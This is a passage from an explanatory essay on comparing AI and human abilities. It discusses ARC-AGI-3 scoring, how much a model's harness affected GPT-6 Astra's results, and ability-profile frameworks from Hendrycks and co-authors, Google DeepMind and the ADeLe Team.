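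The example suggests that language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged abilities, since a single factor can describe all the differences among models even when every model's abilities are uneven compared with a person's. The ADeLe Team considers the two claims inconsistent.

Human exams can also mislead when a model takes them. Mitchell points out that these exams assume the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. People who pass a bar exam usually have the other abilities a lawyer needs, but, as with chess, the same may not be true of a machine.

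### One model, two scores

The ARC puzzles, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, are a careful attempt to give people and machines the same test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the latest version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This version has 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells, without words or instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

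Most of the games are secret because the foundation believes that developers' models had been exposed, by accident or design, to too much of the earlier versions. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the instructions hadn't mentioned the code.

The score depends on the number of actions a player needs. For each level, it is

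(human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 paid volunteers in San Francisco. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the secret ones, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) got to the end. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved another. The 100% therefore describes people collectively, as in the "every task" reading of AI, and few individuals would come near it. The human baseline is demanding for a similar reason, since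 it is the median among those who finished the level and excludes people who got stuck.

An ordinary person's score is therefore well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of the human games that the average tester scored 48%.

Astra took the test in September. A model needs software around it, called a harness, that passes on the state of the game and controls what the model remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's model and carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to keep. OpenAI's own harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

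| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none". The most widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. OpenAI had tested Sol on the public games in July with both of its settings switched on, and Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says the official software at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time.

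The foundation originally refused, with good reason, to use any special harness on its official leaderboard. Hand-built software had taken one model from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another, so the gain came from the engineers' work. But OpenAI's two settings aren't specific to these games, and the company uses them in its ordinary products. The human testers also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so OpenAI's harness seems closer to the conditions they had and better suited to comparing a model with a person. The standard harness is a fairer way to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both.

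Astra beats the average tester on either figure, though the comparison is rough. The 48% comes from the public games, while Astra's scores come from a harder, secret set, on which the average person would probably score less than 48%. The foundation also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

Even so, players with different abilities could score 62.7%. One might finish every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, while another might play about five-eighths of the games perfectly and fail completely at the rest. Someone relying on a player in an unfamiliar game would want to know which kind it was. The foundation did not claim that Astra's results amounted to AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a few of those skills.

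### Profiles instead of totals

Three recent proposals each measure AI against a list of abilities. Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, who proposed the well-educated adult as the standard for AGI in 2025, combine their scores into one percentage. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026) and the ADeLe Team both decline to combine theirs.

| Proposal | Abilities | What it reports | Who sets the weights |
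|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and co-authors | 10, from the theory built on Carroll's hierarchy | One percentage, plus a mark for each area | The authors, who count all ten equally |
| Google DeepMind | 10 "faculties" | The share of people the system beats on each | Nobody across faculties, the testers within each |
| ADeLe | 18 | A level on each scale | The user, by choosing tasks |

Hendrycks and his co-authors give each system a single score that anyone can follow from one year to the next. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. But very different systems can get the same score. A system with full marks in nine areas and nothing in the tenth gets 90%, and so does a system with 90% in every area. If the missing area is long-term memory, the first would be a very poor replacement for an office worker, while the second might do quite well. The equal weights are also a choice, since no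 finding in psychology shows that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and his co-authors reduce these problems by also publishing the ten separate marks, and by reserving the name AGI for systems that match the whole profile.

Ryan Burnell and his DeepMind colleagues propose testing AI systems on ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and knowledge of one's own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For each faculty, testers would give the same secret tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beats. This would put people and machines on ten common scales, each with a clear meaning.

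However, Burnell and colleagues bring back an overall verdict when they interpret the results. They say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". This is the severe rule from the start of the section, under which only the worst test counts. Most adults would probably fall below the median on at least one of the ten faculties, so they would have significant weaknesses too. The phrase is a reasonable warning about a machine that is about to replace people in every kind of work, but an odd description of ordinary adults.

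DeepMind's proposal also requires adding up scores. A single score for memory has to combine tests of memory for facts, events and skills, and the weights matter as much there as they do between faculties. The harness is a problem for the proposal too. Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, and admit that this is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They propose giving the human sample the same tools. The framework has no results yet. The profiles they show are hypothetical, and they say that good tests are lacking for attention, learning, social cognition and knowledge of one's own thinking.

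The ADeLe Team, whose method appeared in *Nature* in 2026, first rates how much a question demands of each of 18 abilities, using a guide that experts wrote for each ability. A question about a falling stone might need a little knowledge of physics, somewhat more quantitative reasoning and hardly any social understanding. The team then checks how often a model succeeds at each level of demand, and the results make up the model's profile.

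One advantage of ADeLe is that its scale is fixed, because a question's demand level depends only on the question and the guide. ECI values depend on which other models and benchmarks are in the calculation, and Epoch AI confirms that they can shift slightly even for a model with no new scores. ADeLe profiles can also predict results on new questions. The team tested this on kinds of task that it had not used to build the predictions. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method on average gave the right one the higher chance of success about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

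The ratings also show what existing benchmarks test. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team listed the abilities its designers claimed to measure and the abilities its questions measured in practice. The two lists never shared more than 40% of their combined abilities, and for nine benchmarks, including ones based on the American SAT and LSAT exams, they shared none. People who build an index from benchmarks may therefore not know which abilities they are giving weight to.

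If scores on separate scales are not combined, two systems often cannot be ranked. With 18 scales, one system is clearly more capable than another only if it is at least as good on all of them, and this will rarely hold between a person and a language model. A hospital can still compare the two by rating the demands of its own tasks, which determine how much each scale matters, and predicting which system should do better on them. A government that wants to know whether AI has overtaken people in general would have to decide which tasks to count.

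Human judgment enters ADeLe through its guides, and a different panel of experts might have chosen 12 abilities or 30. The team found that the starting list matters little as long as researchers check which abilities help to predict results. The team has asked others to help write a newer version, because the first dates from March 2025 and the 15 models in its published profiles are all much weaker than Astra.
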